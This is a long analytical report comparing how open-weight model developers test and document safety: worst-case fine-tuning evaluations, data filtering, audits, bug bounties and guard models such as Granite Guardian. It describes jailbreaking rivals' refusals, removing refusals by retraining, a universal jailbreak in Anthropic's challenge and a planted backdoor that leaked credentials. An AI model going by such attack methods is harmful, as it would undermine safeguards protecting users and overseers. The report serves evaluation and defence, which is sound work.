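| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile of PhD experts), 80% (expert consensus) | All above the first, none above the second |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions about errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | All below both |
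| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions about errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of PhD experts) | All below |

OpenAI's closed model o3 scored highest on all four. In a fifth test, with long written answers, the altered gpt-oss and the models compared with it all seemed able to combine information on every stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI still placed the altered model below High because it fell short on complex laboratory troubleshooting and can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

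That conclusion depends heavily on the last two tests in the table. With 108 questions, a score near 42% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so a model that scores a few points below the median expert might actually be as capable. The size of the gap therefore matters, as well as whether the model fell below the baseline.

In cybersecurity, the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. OpenAI also ran five exercises in which a model had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. No model solved any of them, even with hints. OpenAI cautions that better tools or methods could raise these scores, so the scores are a lower limit on what the model can do.

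OpenAI also measured marginal risk in biology by testing other open-weight models, at first mainly a version of DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than this version of R1 but was less reliable than o3. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI's own follow-up tests found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. These releases lowered the apparent marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks without making the model any safer.

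The comparison also gave OpenAI's model an advantage, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI had altered its own model and, on the long-answer test, let it browse the web. OpenAI used jailbreaks to get past the rivals' refusals but didn't retrain them or let them browse on that test. If the rivals came close under those conditions, an attacker who retrained them or let them browse could probably get better results from them.

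OpenAI's research paper on the tests is slightly more cautious than the model card. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities" among open-weight models but does not substantially advance them. They say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

### What the outside reviewers could check

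METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. One change was to report refusals separately from wrong answers. This matters in a worst-case test because an altered model that still refuses some questions would otherwise look less capable than it is.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and describes its task as "intentionally narrow". It didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to a confidential draft, but it reports that its conclusions stayed the same.

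METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI defined High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't reveal them. Outsiders can see that the altered model scored below certain experts, but not which score would have counted as High. They have to trust that OpenAI set the thresholds before seeing the results and kept to them.

The review also left out a risk that particularly affects open-weight models. OpenAI's definition of an attacker excluded better-funded organisations, such as a biology start-up that greatly improves the model for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights without intending any harm. METR notes that OpenAI didn't ask it to consider such cases.

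### What the four developers published

None of the published Microsoft, NVIDIA or Ai2 results described below matches the gpt-oss tests. In the table, "none" means only that the named material contains no such result.

| Release | Dangerous-capability results | Results for an altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | None in the safety paper | None in the safety paper |
| Phi-4 and later Phi models | None among the published safety figures | None among the published safety figures |
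| Nemotron 3 Ultra | None in the main results | None in the main results |
| Olmo 3 | Multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge | None among the ten safety benchmarks |
| Granite 4.0, smaller Nemotron 3 models | Unclear | Unclear |

A missing result can mean that nobody ran the test or that the developer kept the result private. Readers can't tell from Microsoft's marginal-risk argument for Phi-3, or from its safety figures for the later Phi models, whether the company tested the models' knowledge of weapons.

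*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes training the model on about 135,000 safety examples in seven languages. NVIDIA also trained Ultra to ignore malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a support ticket or a résumé. A program checks whether the model takes the harmful action, which is more reliable than having another model judge its answer.

This training protects Ultra's users from other people's attacks, but it doesn't show whether a user could direct Ultra to attack someone else. NVIDIA's main results table covers agent tasks, science, mathematics, coding, long documents and languages, but has no row for biological weapons, offensive hacking or refusals.

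NVIDIA may have recorded more elsewhere. It promises in its risk policy to store "all relevant data" from its risk evaluations in its model cards, so an evaluator should check those next and ask the company about anything missing. NVIDIA should expect questions about frontier risks because it describes Ultra as "frontier-scale" on its model-hosting site.

Ai2 published the closest equivalent, its WMDP scores for weapons-related knowledge. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, well above chance. Some of the 67% that Olmo 3.1 32B Think scored may therefore come from clues in the wording. WMDP also doesn't test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, as ProtocolQA does.

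IBM's voluntary commitments don't show whether it tested an altered version of Granite 4.0. An evaluator should ask IBM whether it did, what baseline it used for comparison, and what result would have stopped the release.

### When low scores are enough

Repeating OpenAI's work for every small model would be wasteful. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs for one baseline and 12 for another, which a non-profit could hardly do for each checkpoint it publishes. If OpenAI's own specialists couldn't get gpt-oss-120b to the High capability threshold, an attacker is unlikely to get there with a model that has far less scientific knowledge and writes much worse code. Ordinary benchmarks, which most developers already run, can show that a model is that weak.

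However, small models can also be capable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, and can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. It solved 60.7% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while the larger gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4%. OpenAI ran its worst-case tests only on the larger model.

A tester could therefore screen models by their scores. In the example below, a model can skip the expert tests if it scores at least 15 points below gpt-oss-120b on all three benchmarks. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU tests broad knowledge.

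| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | Highest score that passes the screen | gpt-oss-20b | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 80.1 | 65.1 | 71.5 | 87.0 | To be run |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.4 | 47.4 | 60.7 | 70.7 | To be run |
| MMLU | 90.0 | 75.0 | 85.3 | 89.1 (base version) | 69 |

The 15-point margin is a judgement, but it has to be fairly large because a little extra training can improve a model a lot. In one NVIDIA experiment, adding synthetic exam-style questions to a short training run raised a base model's GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9. Some of that gain may only reflect skill at answering exam questions, but a tester can't assume that all of it does.

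Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, passes on MMLU, where it gets about three times as many questions wrong as gpt-oss-120b. The tester still has to run the science and coding benchmarks. If the model passes those too, the tester can reasonably skip the expert tests for biology and hacking. Passing wouldn't rule out misuse for spam or fraud, which require much less knowledge.

Ultra fails on all three, and it scores higher than gpt-oss-120b on science and coding. The companies ran their own tests with different settings, so a gap of a few points wouldn't mean much. But even the lowest SWE-bench score NVIDIA reports across different agent software, 65%, is far above the limit. The gpt-oss result can't show that Ultra is safe, so NVIDIA would need to run its own dangerous-capability tests, including on an altered version of Ultra.

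Ultra's failure on the screen means only that easily gathered evidence isn't enough to rule out that it is dangerous. Further testing could sensibly start with complete attacks on simulated networks, because NVIDIA built Ultra to carry out long tasks on its own. It completed 56.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. NVIDIA also reports a score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics that would fall between those of the second- and third-placed human contestants. Both results reflect skills that a hacker uses, though neither measures hacking itself.

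The tester also has to screen the right version of the model. The base version of Ultra scored 50.0 on GPQA, which would have passed that part of the screen, but the finished model scored 87.0. Nemotron's base models and NVIDIA's post-training data and recipes are public. A developer that releases only a base model should therefore consider how capable it could become after post-training.

NVIDIA could reasonably reply that Ultra adds little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It compared Ultra with six of them, and all six scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, while four scored higher on GPQA. But OpenAI had to run biology tests on rival models before it could make that argument for gpt-oss, and general scores alone wouldn't have been enough. Running the same tests on Ultra's rivals would show whether the argument holds for Ultra and give other developers a baseline.

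### Removing hazardous material before training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological content out of the training data for gpt-oss, reusing filters from GPT-4o. In the model card, OpenAI doesn't report how much it removed or how the model would have scored without the filter, so outsiders can't tell how much the filter contributed to the results.

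O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological threats.

The filter used a keyword search to flag any document containing at least two terms from a list. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and returned those it labeled harmless to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

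| Filter | Removed from main training data | Removed from final training data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: keywords only | 8.42% of documents | 9.36% of documents |
| Weak: classifier added for the final training data | 8.42% of documents | 4.96% of documents |

In the final training data, the classifier kept almost half of the documents that the keywords had flagged. A developer that relies on keywords alone therefore discards a lot of ordinary scientific text.

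Because people can guess many WMDP answers, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a harder format in which the model doesn't see the list of options, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pre-training could withstand. Retraining on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so companies that adapt an open-weight model for ordinary purposes won't accidentally undo the protection.

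O'Brien and colleagues demonstrate some of the protection's limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. Filtering alone would be weaker for an agent such as Ultra, which NVIDIA trained to search the web, than for a model that answers only from memory.

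O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. They expect good data to be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They leave open how much effort a genuinely dangerous dataset would take.

Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning precise facts, but it doesn't seem to control general behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text before training and found that the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Filtering therefore can't replace the refusal training described for Phi and Olmo.

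The experiment also doesn't show what would happen in a large commercial model. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size and hadn't been trained as assistants. The researchers measured knowledge with proxy questions, not practical laboratory skill. They also left virology and medical genomics out of their check on harmless biology, because those subjects overlap with the material they removed. So the results don't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a vaccine researcher.

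Developers also have to filter the data before pre-training. If a worst-case test finds dangerous knowledge in a finished Nemotron or Granite model, the developer can't filter it out without repeating most of the training. Because Olmo's data and code are public, another laboratory could study the effect of filtering by retraining a small Olmo model without the hazardous biology data and comparing it with the original.

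## Auditing the process and shipping separate filters: IBM's Granite

IBM supports Granite with its own safety tests, an outside audit, a bug bounty and signed files. It also publishes Granite Guardian, a guard model that customers can run alongside Granite. Only some of these measures show how a Granite model responds when someone asks for help with something harmful.

### The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

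The International Organization for Standardization introduced ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI, in 2023. Gauthier and Leist explain in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the standard defines an AI management system, meaning the policies, practices and safeguards an organisation uses when it develops and deploys AI. To certify such a system, an auditor examines the organisation's governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards.

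IBM's certificate covers the management system for the Granite language models. Schellman, an accredited certification company, completed the process in under three months and found no failures to meet the standard.

A customer can't learn from that result how any Granite model behaves. Suppose a company's rules require staff to run a jailbreak test before each release and a manager to sign off on the outcome. An auditor can confirm that both happened. If the model complied with half of the jailbreaks and the manager accepted this, the company still followed its rules.

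IBM's own descriptions differ on what was certified. Gauthier and Leist write about a certified management system, but Soule and Bergmann call the Granite 4.0 models themselves "the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification". They add that organisations can build with the models confidently even in high-stakes settings. A hospital can't conclude that from the audit, and would have to test the model on its own tasks. Since the audit, IBM has released two more generations, Granite 4.1 and 4.2. Because the certificate applies to the management system, IBM can release a new model under it without an auditor examining that model.

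There are still good reasons to audit the process. IBM keeps records of origin and licence for more than 2.7 petabytes of training data, and nobody can check those records from the weights alone. An auditor inside the company could also find out who has the authority to stop a release and whether they set a pass mark in advance, details that the published accounts of Phi and Olmo leave out. A sound process should also benefit the next model, whereas a benchmark score applies to only one version.

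Outsiders get little of this benefit unless the company publishes what the auditor saw. Gauthier and Leist don't describe Granite's release criteria. A customer should therefore ask IBM for the certificate's exact scope and the test results that IBM considers good enough for release.

### The bug bounty and other outside testers

IBM offered up to $100,000 in total for successful attacks on Granite through HackerOne, a company that organises security testing by outside researchers. According to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*, invited researchers look for jailbreaks in a setup like a business deployment, with the Granite Guardian filter switched on. IBM planned to turn their attacks into new training data. HackerOne says that both flaws in the filter and flaws in the model count.

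This scope suits IBM's business customers. IBM Research argues that finding a jailbreak Guardian would have stopped isn't much use. But people who want to misuse the downloaded weights can run them without Guardian, which the bounty doesn't cover. A second bounty with Guardian off would show how well Granite's own refusals resist jailbreaks.

IBM and HackerOne both announced the programme before the first researchers started, and IBM doesn't appear to have published any results since. Some findings may be delayed because IBM's general policy on security flaws, which may differ from the bounty's own rules, recommends that researchers wait at least 30 days after a fix before publishing. The maximum reward is public, but outsiders don't yet know how many people took part or what they found.

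The reporting on Anthropic's bounty on the same platform is more useful because it shows how hard people tried and that the defence eventually failed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a protected version of Claude. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them got through all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak.

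IBM Research reports one figure for Granite and Guardian together, a jailbreak success rate of 0.03% on HarmBench, or about one success in 3,300 attempts. Ai2's version of that benchmark has 320 prompts, so IBM probably tried many attacks on each prompt. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the number of harmless prompts the same setup blocked.

Soule and Bergmann report that EY, an accounting and consulting firm, and Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, tested the capabilities of the Granite 4.0 models on their own use cases before release. IBM planned to use their feedback in future updates. Such trials can reveal weaknesses such as poor handling of long contracts, but nothing in the account suggests that either company looked for harmful behaviour or could have delayed the launch.

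IBM has also worked with outside partners on red teaming, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. The article doesn't name the partners, give their findings or state whether they attacked any models before release. For its own red teaming, IBM uses ARES, an open-source program from its research division. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* describes single attacks and conversations that adapt to the model's answers.

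### Signed model files

Starting with Granite 4.0, IBM began signing its published model files. Signing software calculates a code from the files' contents and attaches a signature that only IBM should be able to produce. After downloading the model, a user can run a program that repeats the calculation and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed, added or removed a file.

This helps a company that gets Granite from another website, where someone could have replaced it with a version trained to misbehave. It also lets a tester confirm that they examined the same files a customer will run.

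But a valid signature proves only where the files came from. IBM could sign a model that answered every harmful request, and it would still pass the check. Signing also doesn't prevent misuse, because someone who removes Granite's refusals can ignore the failed check. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that the method may change.

### Granite's safety training and scores

IBM improves Granite's safety much as Microsoft improved Phi-3's. A team runs the model through recent safety benchmarks, looks for gaps and generates synthetic training examples to fill them. IBM Research reports that the company has about 80 written policies on sensitive topics, and that the team creates a set of questions and model answers for each one.

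Written policies let testers compare a model's answer with what IBM intended. Choosing training data based on benchmark results can inflate the scores on those benchmarks, as it could for Phi-3.

In their launch article for Granite 4.0, Soule and Bergmann mention extensive internal testing and red teaming but give no safety scores. They refer readers to the model cards for further results. IBM's *Granite-4.1-8B* (2026), a model card, includes safety scores for all three sizes of the next generation:

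| Benchmark | Granite 4.1 3B | Granite 4.1 8B | Granite 4.1 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 93.95 | 95.80 | 96.41 |
| AttaQ | 81.88 | 81.19 | 85.76 |
| Tulu 3 safety average | 66.84 | 75.57 | 78.19 |

SALAD-Bench and AttaQ both test responses to harmful questions. The third row is an average from the Tulu 3 suite, which Ai2 used for Olmo and which includes many jailbreaks. On that suite, the 8-billion-parameter model scores barely above the 74.3 that Ai2 measured for Granite 3.3 8B, and all three sizes score below the 82.4 that a model would get by refusing everything. A customer who saw only the first row might think the safety work was nearly finished.

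IBM publishes only the average for that suite, so readers can't tell whether the newer models still have Granite 3.3's weakness against one old family of jailbreaks, or whether they lost points by refusing harmless requests. The card has no safety scores for other developers' models.

In August 2026 IBM released Granite 4.2, whose models reason in writing before they answer. IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026) describes a training phase that covered helpfulness, conversation and safety, but its results table has no safety benchmark. One was especially needed for this release, because reasoning may have lowered Granite's safety scores, as it did Qwen 3 8B's.

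The new models are also more capable. The 30-billion-parameter version scores 66.4 on GPQA's science questions and solves 57% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Both scores are above the limits in the example screen based on gpt-oss-120b, so under that screen IBM would have to run expert tests for biology and hacking.

IBM is also working with the company Hirundo on "machine unlearning", which aims to reduce unwanted outputs without retraining the whole model. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes this as work still to come, so it isn't evidence about the version people can download now.

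### How Granite Guardian works

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) introduced two guard models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, both built from Granite 3.0. IBM made the current version, Guardian 4.1, by retraining Granite 4.1 8B, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*. Guardian 4.1 can check the input or output of any language model, including other companies' closed models.

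| What Guardian reads | Problems it looks for |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt | Jailbreaks, social bias, profanity, sexual content, violence, unethical behaviour |
| The model's answer | The same kinds of harm, apart from jailbreaks |
| Documents retrieved to help with a question | Documents that have nothing to do with the question |
| The answer and those documents together | Claims the documents don't support |
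| The question and the answer together | An answer that doesn't address the question |
| A call to a tool | Invented or badly formed instructions |

The tool check came after the original paper. Many of these problems are ordinary errors that have little to do with malicious use, but they matter a great deal to a company that answers customers' questions from its own manuals.

Guardian checks for one kind of risk at a time. Software puts the text into a template that defines the risk and includes a question about whether it is present. Guardian outputs "yes" or "no", and the probabilities it assigns to those two words indicate its confidence. The operator can then block all text that gets a "yes", block only text that gets a confident "yes", or record the text for a person to read.

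Customers can write their own definitions, but the wording matters. Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* documents a tool that rejects a text when Guardian answers "yes" and accepts it when Guardian answers "no". If a company wrote its definition as "the answer is polite", the tool would reject polite answers.

For part of the training data, three people separately labelled each of 7,000 prompts and their answers. Padhi and colleagues list 18 annotators, all in the United States. Agreement on prompts was lowest for jailbreaks, at 0.725, while every other category reached at least 0.817. A model trained on those labels is likely to be least dependable on jailbreaks.

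Some of the paper's examples are debatable. Padhi and colleagues would have Guardian flag a question about how to work out a phone's PIN, which people locked out of their own phones also ask. They would also have it flag a question about how to use a taser on someone, which a security guard might ask for a good reason.

### Guardian's published accuracy

Padhi and colleagues report that Guardian has an AUC of 0.871 for harmful content and 0.854 for the checks on retrieved documents. An AUC of 0.871 means that Guardian would give a randomly chosen harmful text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 87% of the time.

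The newer figures use F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IBM Research (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.79 for Guardian 4.1 on a set of safety tests unlike its training data, down from 0.81 for version 3.3. Balanced accuracy at spotting faulty tool calls rose from 0.74 to 0.79, and the new version is much better at judging whether an answer follows several instructions at once. IBM presents version 4.1 as a direct replacement for 3.3, but a customer who mainly wants to catch harmful text should compare the two before switching.

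Outsiders have also ranked Guardian. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tests guard models that are already public. The ranking shows that Guardian compares well with other filters, but all of them might block too many harmless prompts.

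### How many harmless prompts a filter blocks

A company needs to know how often the filter will reject ordinary customers, and none of the scores above measures this. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of incoming prompts that are harmful.

This example uses assumed rates, not measurements of Guardian. A company receives 100,000 prompts a day, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. Each day it therefore catches 90 of the 100 harmful prompts and blocks 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 55 harmless prompts for each harmful one it catches.

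In general:

harmless prompts blocked per harmful prompt caught = ((1 − b) × f) / (b × d)

Here b is the base rate, f is the share of harmless prompts the filter blocks, and d is the share of harmful prompts it catches. The table holds d at 90% and varies b and f.

| Harmful share of prompts | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | Harmful caught per 100,000 | Harmless blocked per 100,000 | Harmless blocked per harmful caught |
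|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 55.5 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 11.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |

The filter's F1 would be 0.92 in the first row, which resembles a benchmark where half of the prompts are harmful. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 0.03 in the third row. A published F1 is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter would work on a service where nearly all prompts are harmless.

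The operator can raise the threshold for blocking, which spares more harmless prompts but lets more harmful ones through. They can also send flagged prompts to a person or a second model, which would be manageable for 1,000 prompts a day but expensive for 5,000. IBM describes the main Guardian models as suitable for risk assessment, monitoring and spot checks, where a false alarm does less harm than when the system blocks a customer.

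To choose a threshold, a company should run the filter on its own past prompts that people have confirmed are harmless. If the filter wrongly blocks about 1% of them, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 0.2 with 10,000.

### NVIDIA's guard models

NVIDIA also publishes guard models. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two of them with other filters while testing their own new guard model. The table gives average F1 scores, as percentages, on text benchmarks.

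| Guard model | Judging prompts | Judging answers |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| Ai2 WildGuard 7B | 77.1 | 74.7 |
| Meta Llama Guard 3 8B | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| Alibaba Qwen3Guard 8B, loose setting | 84.2 | 76.3 |
| Alibaba Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 76.8 | 78.8 |

NVIDIA's smaller model does about as well as its larger one, which helps anyone with limited memory. Both are noticeably worse at judging answers than at judging prompts. This matters because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a harmful answer, and a filter on the answers is the last chance to catch it. WildGuard, the classifier Ai2 uses to score Olmo's safety, judges answers slightly better than either NVIDIA model, although one of the benchmarks comes from WildGuard's own project.

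The main comparison doesn't include Granite Guardian, and IBM's F1 of 0.79 comes from a different collection of tests, so nobody can rank the IBM and NVIDIA filters from those numbers. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, NVIDIA's newest filter, as one of their two models. A buyer would have to run the current Guardian and Nemotron models on the same prompts to compare them.

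Some companies may choose a filter based on the languages it covers. IBM trained and tested the previous Guardian models only in English, according to its documentation, whereas NVIDIA's newest filter covers 12 languages. Granite 4.1 itself also supports 12 languages, and a company that runs it in Czech or Arabic should test Guardian in that language before relying on it.

### When the filter is off

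IBM recommends Guardian in Granite's model cards, but the licence lets anyone run Granite alone. Without Guardian, the 0.03% figure no longer applies, and the only remaining safeguard is Granite's own training. When Ai2 tested Granite 3.3 8B without a filter, about 14% of its answers to HarmBench prompts were harmful. The two rates come from different attacks and perhaps different versions, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much Guardian adds.

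Honest users may also go without a filter because it is too large for their hardware. Guardian 4.1 has 8 billion parameters, so a laptop that can barely run the 3-billion-parameter Granite won't have enough memory for it. That Granite model also has the lowest Tulu 3 safety score of the three sizes. IBM offers a much smaller filter with 38 million parameters, but it detects only hate, abuse and profanity.

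Even a filter that stays on may miss the same attacks as the model it protects. Suppose Granite complies with 10% of harmful prompts and Guardian misses 10% of them. If the two fail independently, only 1% get past both. But Guardian 4.1 comes from Granite 4.1, so a disguised prompt that gets past one could well get past the other. A tester can check this by running Guardian on the harmful prompts that Granite answered and counting how many it misses.

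The tester should report results for Granite alone and for Granite with Guardian, and state Guardian's filtering threshold. Switching Guardian off partway through a test is also worthwhile, because it shows whether the system stops answering or continues without the filter.

### Who tested the models before publication

Outsiders have examined Granite in several ways, but little of that work tested a model's safety before IBM released it.

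| Outside party | What it examined | Before publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Schellman | IBM's management system | Yes, before Granite 4.0 |
| EY and Lockheed Martin | Granite 4.0 on their own business tasks | Yes |
| Stanford's HELM project | How well Granite 4.0 follows instructions | Apparently, since the launch article includes the result |
| Unnamed red-team partners | Granite models | Not stated |
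| HackerOne's researchers | Jailbreaks with Guardian on | Not stated |
| GuardBench | Guardian models | No |

The unnamed red-team partners might have done such a test, but IBM would have to publish the dates and model versions to show that they did. The bounty could also have found serious problems in Granite before a release, depending on which version the researchers attacked.

It is unclear whether a government institute tested any of the four developers' open models before release. Microsoft has testing agreements with American and British institutes, but these don't show that the institutes tested a Phi model. IBM's articles about the certificate and Granite 4.0 don't mention a government tester. Institutes may also keep their work confidential, so they could have tested a model without publishing the result.

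The Olmo 3 paper's safety evaluation mentions no human red team, and NVIDIA measured most of its Nemotron figures itself. An evaluator should ask each company which outsiders tested the exact version it published, whether they tested it with the filter off, and whether a bad result could have delayed the release.

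## Reading the model cards and technical reports

A company that wants to use an open-weight model usually has to judge its safety from documents, including the model card, the technical report, the licence and, for NVIDIA's models, short "subcards" on safety, privacy, bias and explainability. An evaluator should collect all of them before deciding that something is missing. For example, the model card for Microsoft's *Phi-3.5-mini instruct (128k)* refers to "robust safety measures" but has no safety scores. Microsoft published some for this model in the technical report of its successor, Phi-4-mini.

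### Six checks

An evaluator can work through the same list for every release:

1. Write down the exact version and look for safety results that belong to it.
2. For each result, find the method, the number of prompts, and who or what graded the answers.
3. Check that the developer tested rival models in the same way.
4. Look for a specific failure, with a rate or an example.
5. If the developer mentions red teaming, find out who attacked the model, what they tried and what they found.
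6. Look for the person or committee that approved the release, and the result that would have stopped it.

Matching test results to a model version starts with checking the file. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking the file's cryptographic signature before testing the model. If there is no signature, the company should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

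Security researchers at ProjectDiscovery showed why the order matters when they used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a Qwen model. When triggered, the backdoor made the model leak a project's credentials. The scores on the original model's card, though still correct, would not apply to the altered copy.

Preview versions can also be confused with finished models. In June 2026 Microsoft let developers try a pre-release Aion Instruct and asked for feedback to guide "final optimizations". The finished model came out in November, so a safety test of the preview wouldn't cover it. Dates in a card can reveal similar problems. NVIDIA's (2026) card for Nemotron 3 Ultra dates the model from December 2025 to April 2026 but gives May 2026 as the cutoff for its post-training data. This is probably a slip, but it is worth asking which date is right, because any training after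 a safety test would make the results out of date.

The precision of a defect rate depends on the number of prompts tested. Microsoft reports a defect rate of 1.4% for the newest Phi model on text prompts. That could mean 7 failures in 500 prompts, with a 95% margin of error of about 1 percentage point, or 70 failures in 5,000, with a margin of about 0.3 points.

Comparisons can mislead even when every number is accurate. In the card for Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA (2026) reports that Super solved 60.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 41.9%. OpenAI's own figure for gpt-oss-120b is 62.4%, which would put it slightly ahead. NVIDIA's comparison is fair in that it ran both models with the same agent software, OpenHands, but that software may suit one model better than the other. Safety scores also depend on the set-up, since a different system prompt or grader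 can change a refusal rate. Two developers' published safety scores are therefore comparable only if both used the same test and settings.

General warnings don't count as reported failures. The Phi-3.5-mini card has a long list of these warnings, including that the model can produce offensive content and that fraud, spam or malware "may be possible". A reader learns what to test for, but not how often the problems occur. NVIDIA is more specific about one problem in the Ultra card. Some of the models that wrote Ultra's training data produced answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, so NVIDIA used keyword filters to remove those answers. It doesn't report how many it removed or whether the finished model still shows the same bias.

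### The checks applied to four current releases

The table covers the safety testing of one recent release from each developer. "Absent" means the named document doesn't provide the item. The developer may have done the work and published it elsewhere, or kept it private.

| Check | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, technical report | Nemotron 3 Ultra, model card | Granite 4.2 8B, model card | Olmo 3.1 32B, Olmo 3 paper |
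|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for this version | Present: defect rates of 1.4% (text) and 4.5% (images) | Absent: refers readers to "Safety and Explainability Subcards" | Absent: no safety benchmark in the results table | Present: separate scores for 3.1 Think and 3.1 Instruct |
| Method and sample size | Partial: automated red teaming, but no number of prompts | Absent: the published settings are for capability tests | Absent: no safety test to describe | Present: prompts, grader and three runs per benchmark |
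| Fair comparison | Absent: no other model's defect rates | Absent: compares six rivals on capability only | Absent: no safety scores for rivals | Present: Ai2 ran the rival models itself |
| Failures | Partial: a higher rate on images, but no breakdown by harm | Partial: "nationalistic narratives" in training data, but no rate for the model | Absent: no failure rate | Partial: weak jailbreak scores in the tables, little discussion |
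| Red teaming | Partial: tested jailbreaks, but gives no separate rate | Absent: no red-team result | Absent: no red-team result | Absent: automated benchmarks only |
| Release decision | Absent: six authors, but no approver | Absent: tells developers to consult "their internal model team" | Absent: no approver or pass mark | Partial: describes how Ai2 chose a version, but no approver or pass mark |

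Olmo does best because Ai2 published enough detail for an outsider to repeat its tests. But a mark of "present" doesn't mean the result was good. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, for example, refused only 54.7% of the DAN jailbreak prompts. Adding up the marks would also be a mistake, because a developer could earn several by carefully testing for a harm that hardly matters.

The lack of a named decision-maker is the most consistent gap. The technical report for the newest Phi lists six authors, but authorship doesn't give anyone the power to delay a model. Elsewhere, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Ai2 each describe committees or executives with some role in safety, but these four documents don't show whether any of them saw the results.

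Safety scores for one version of a model may not apply to the next. For example, IBM's scores for Granite 4.1 don't apply to Granite 4.2, because IBM published them before it added reasoning.

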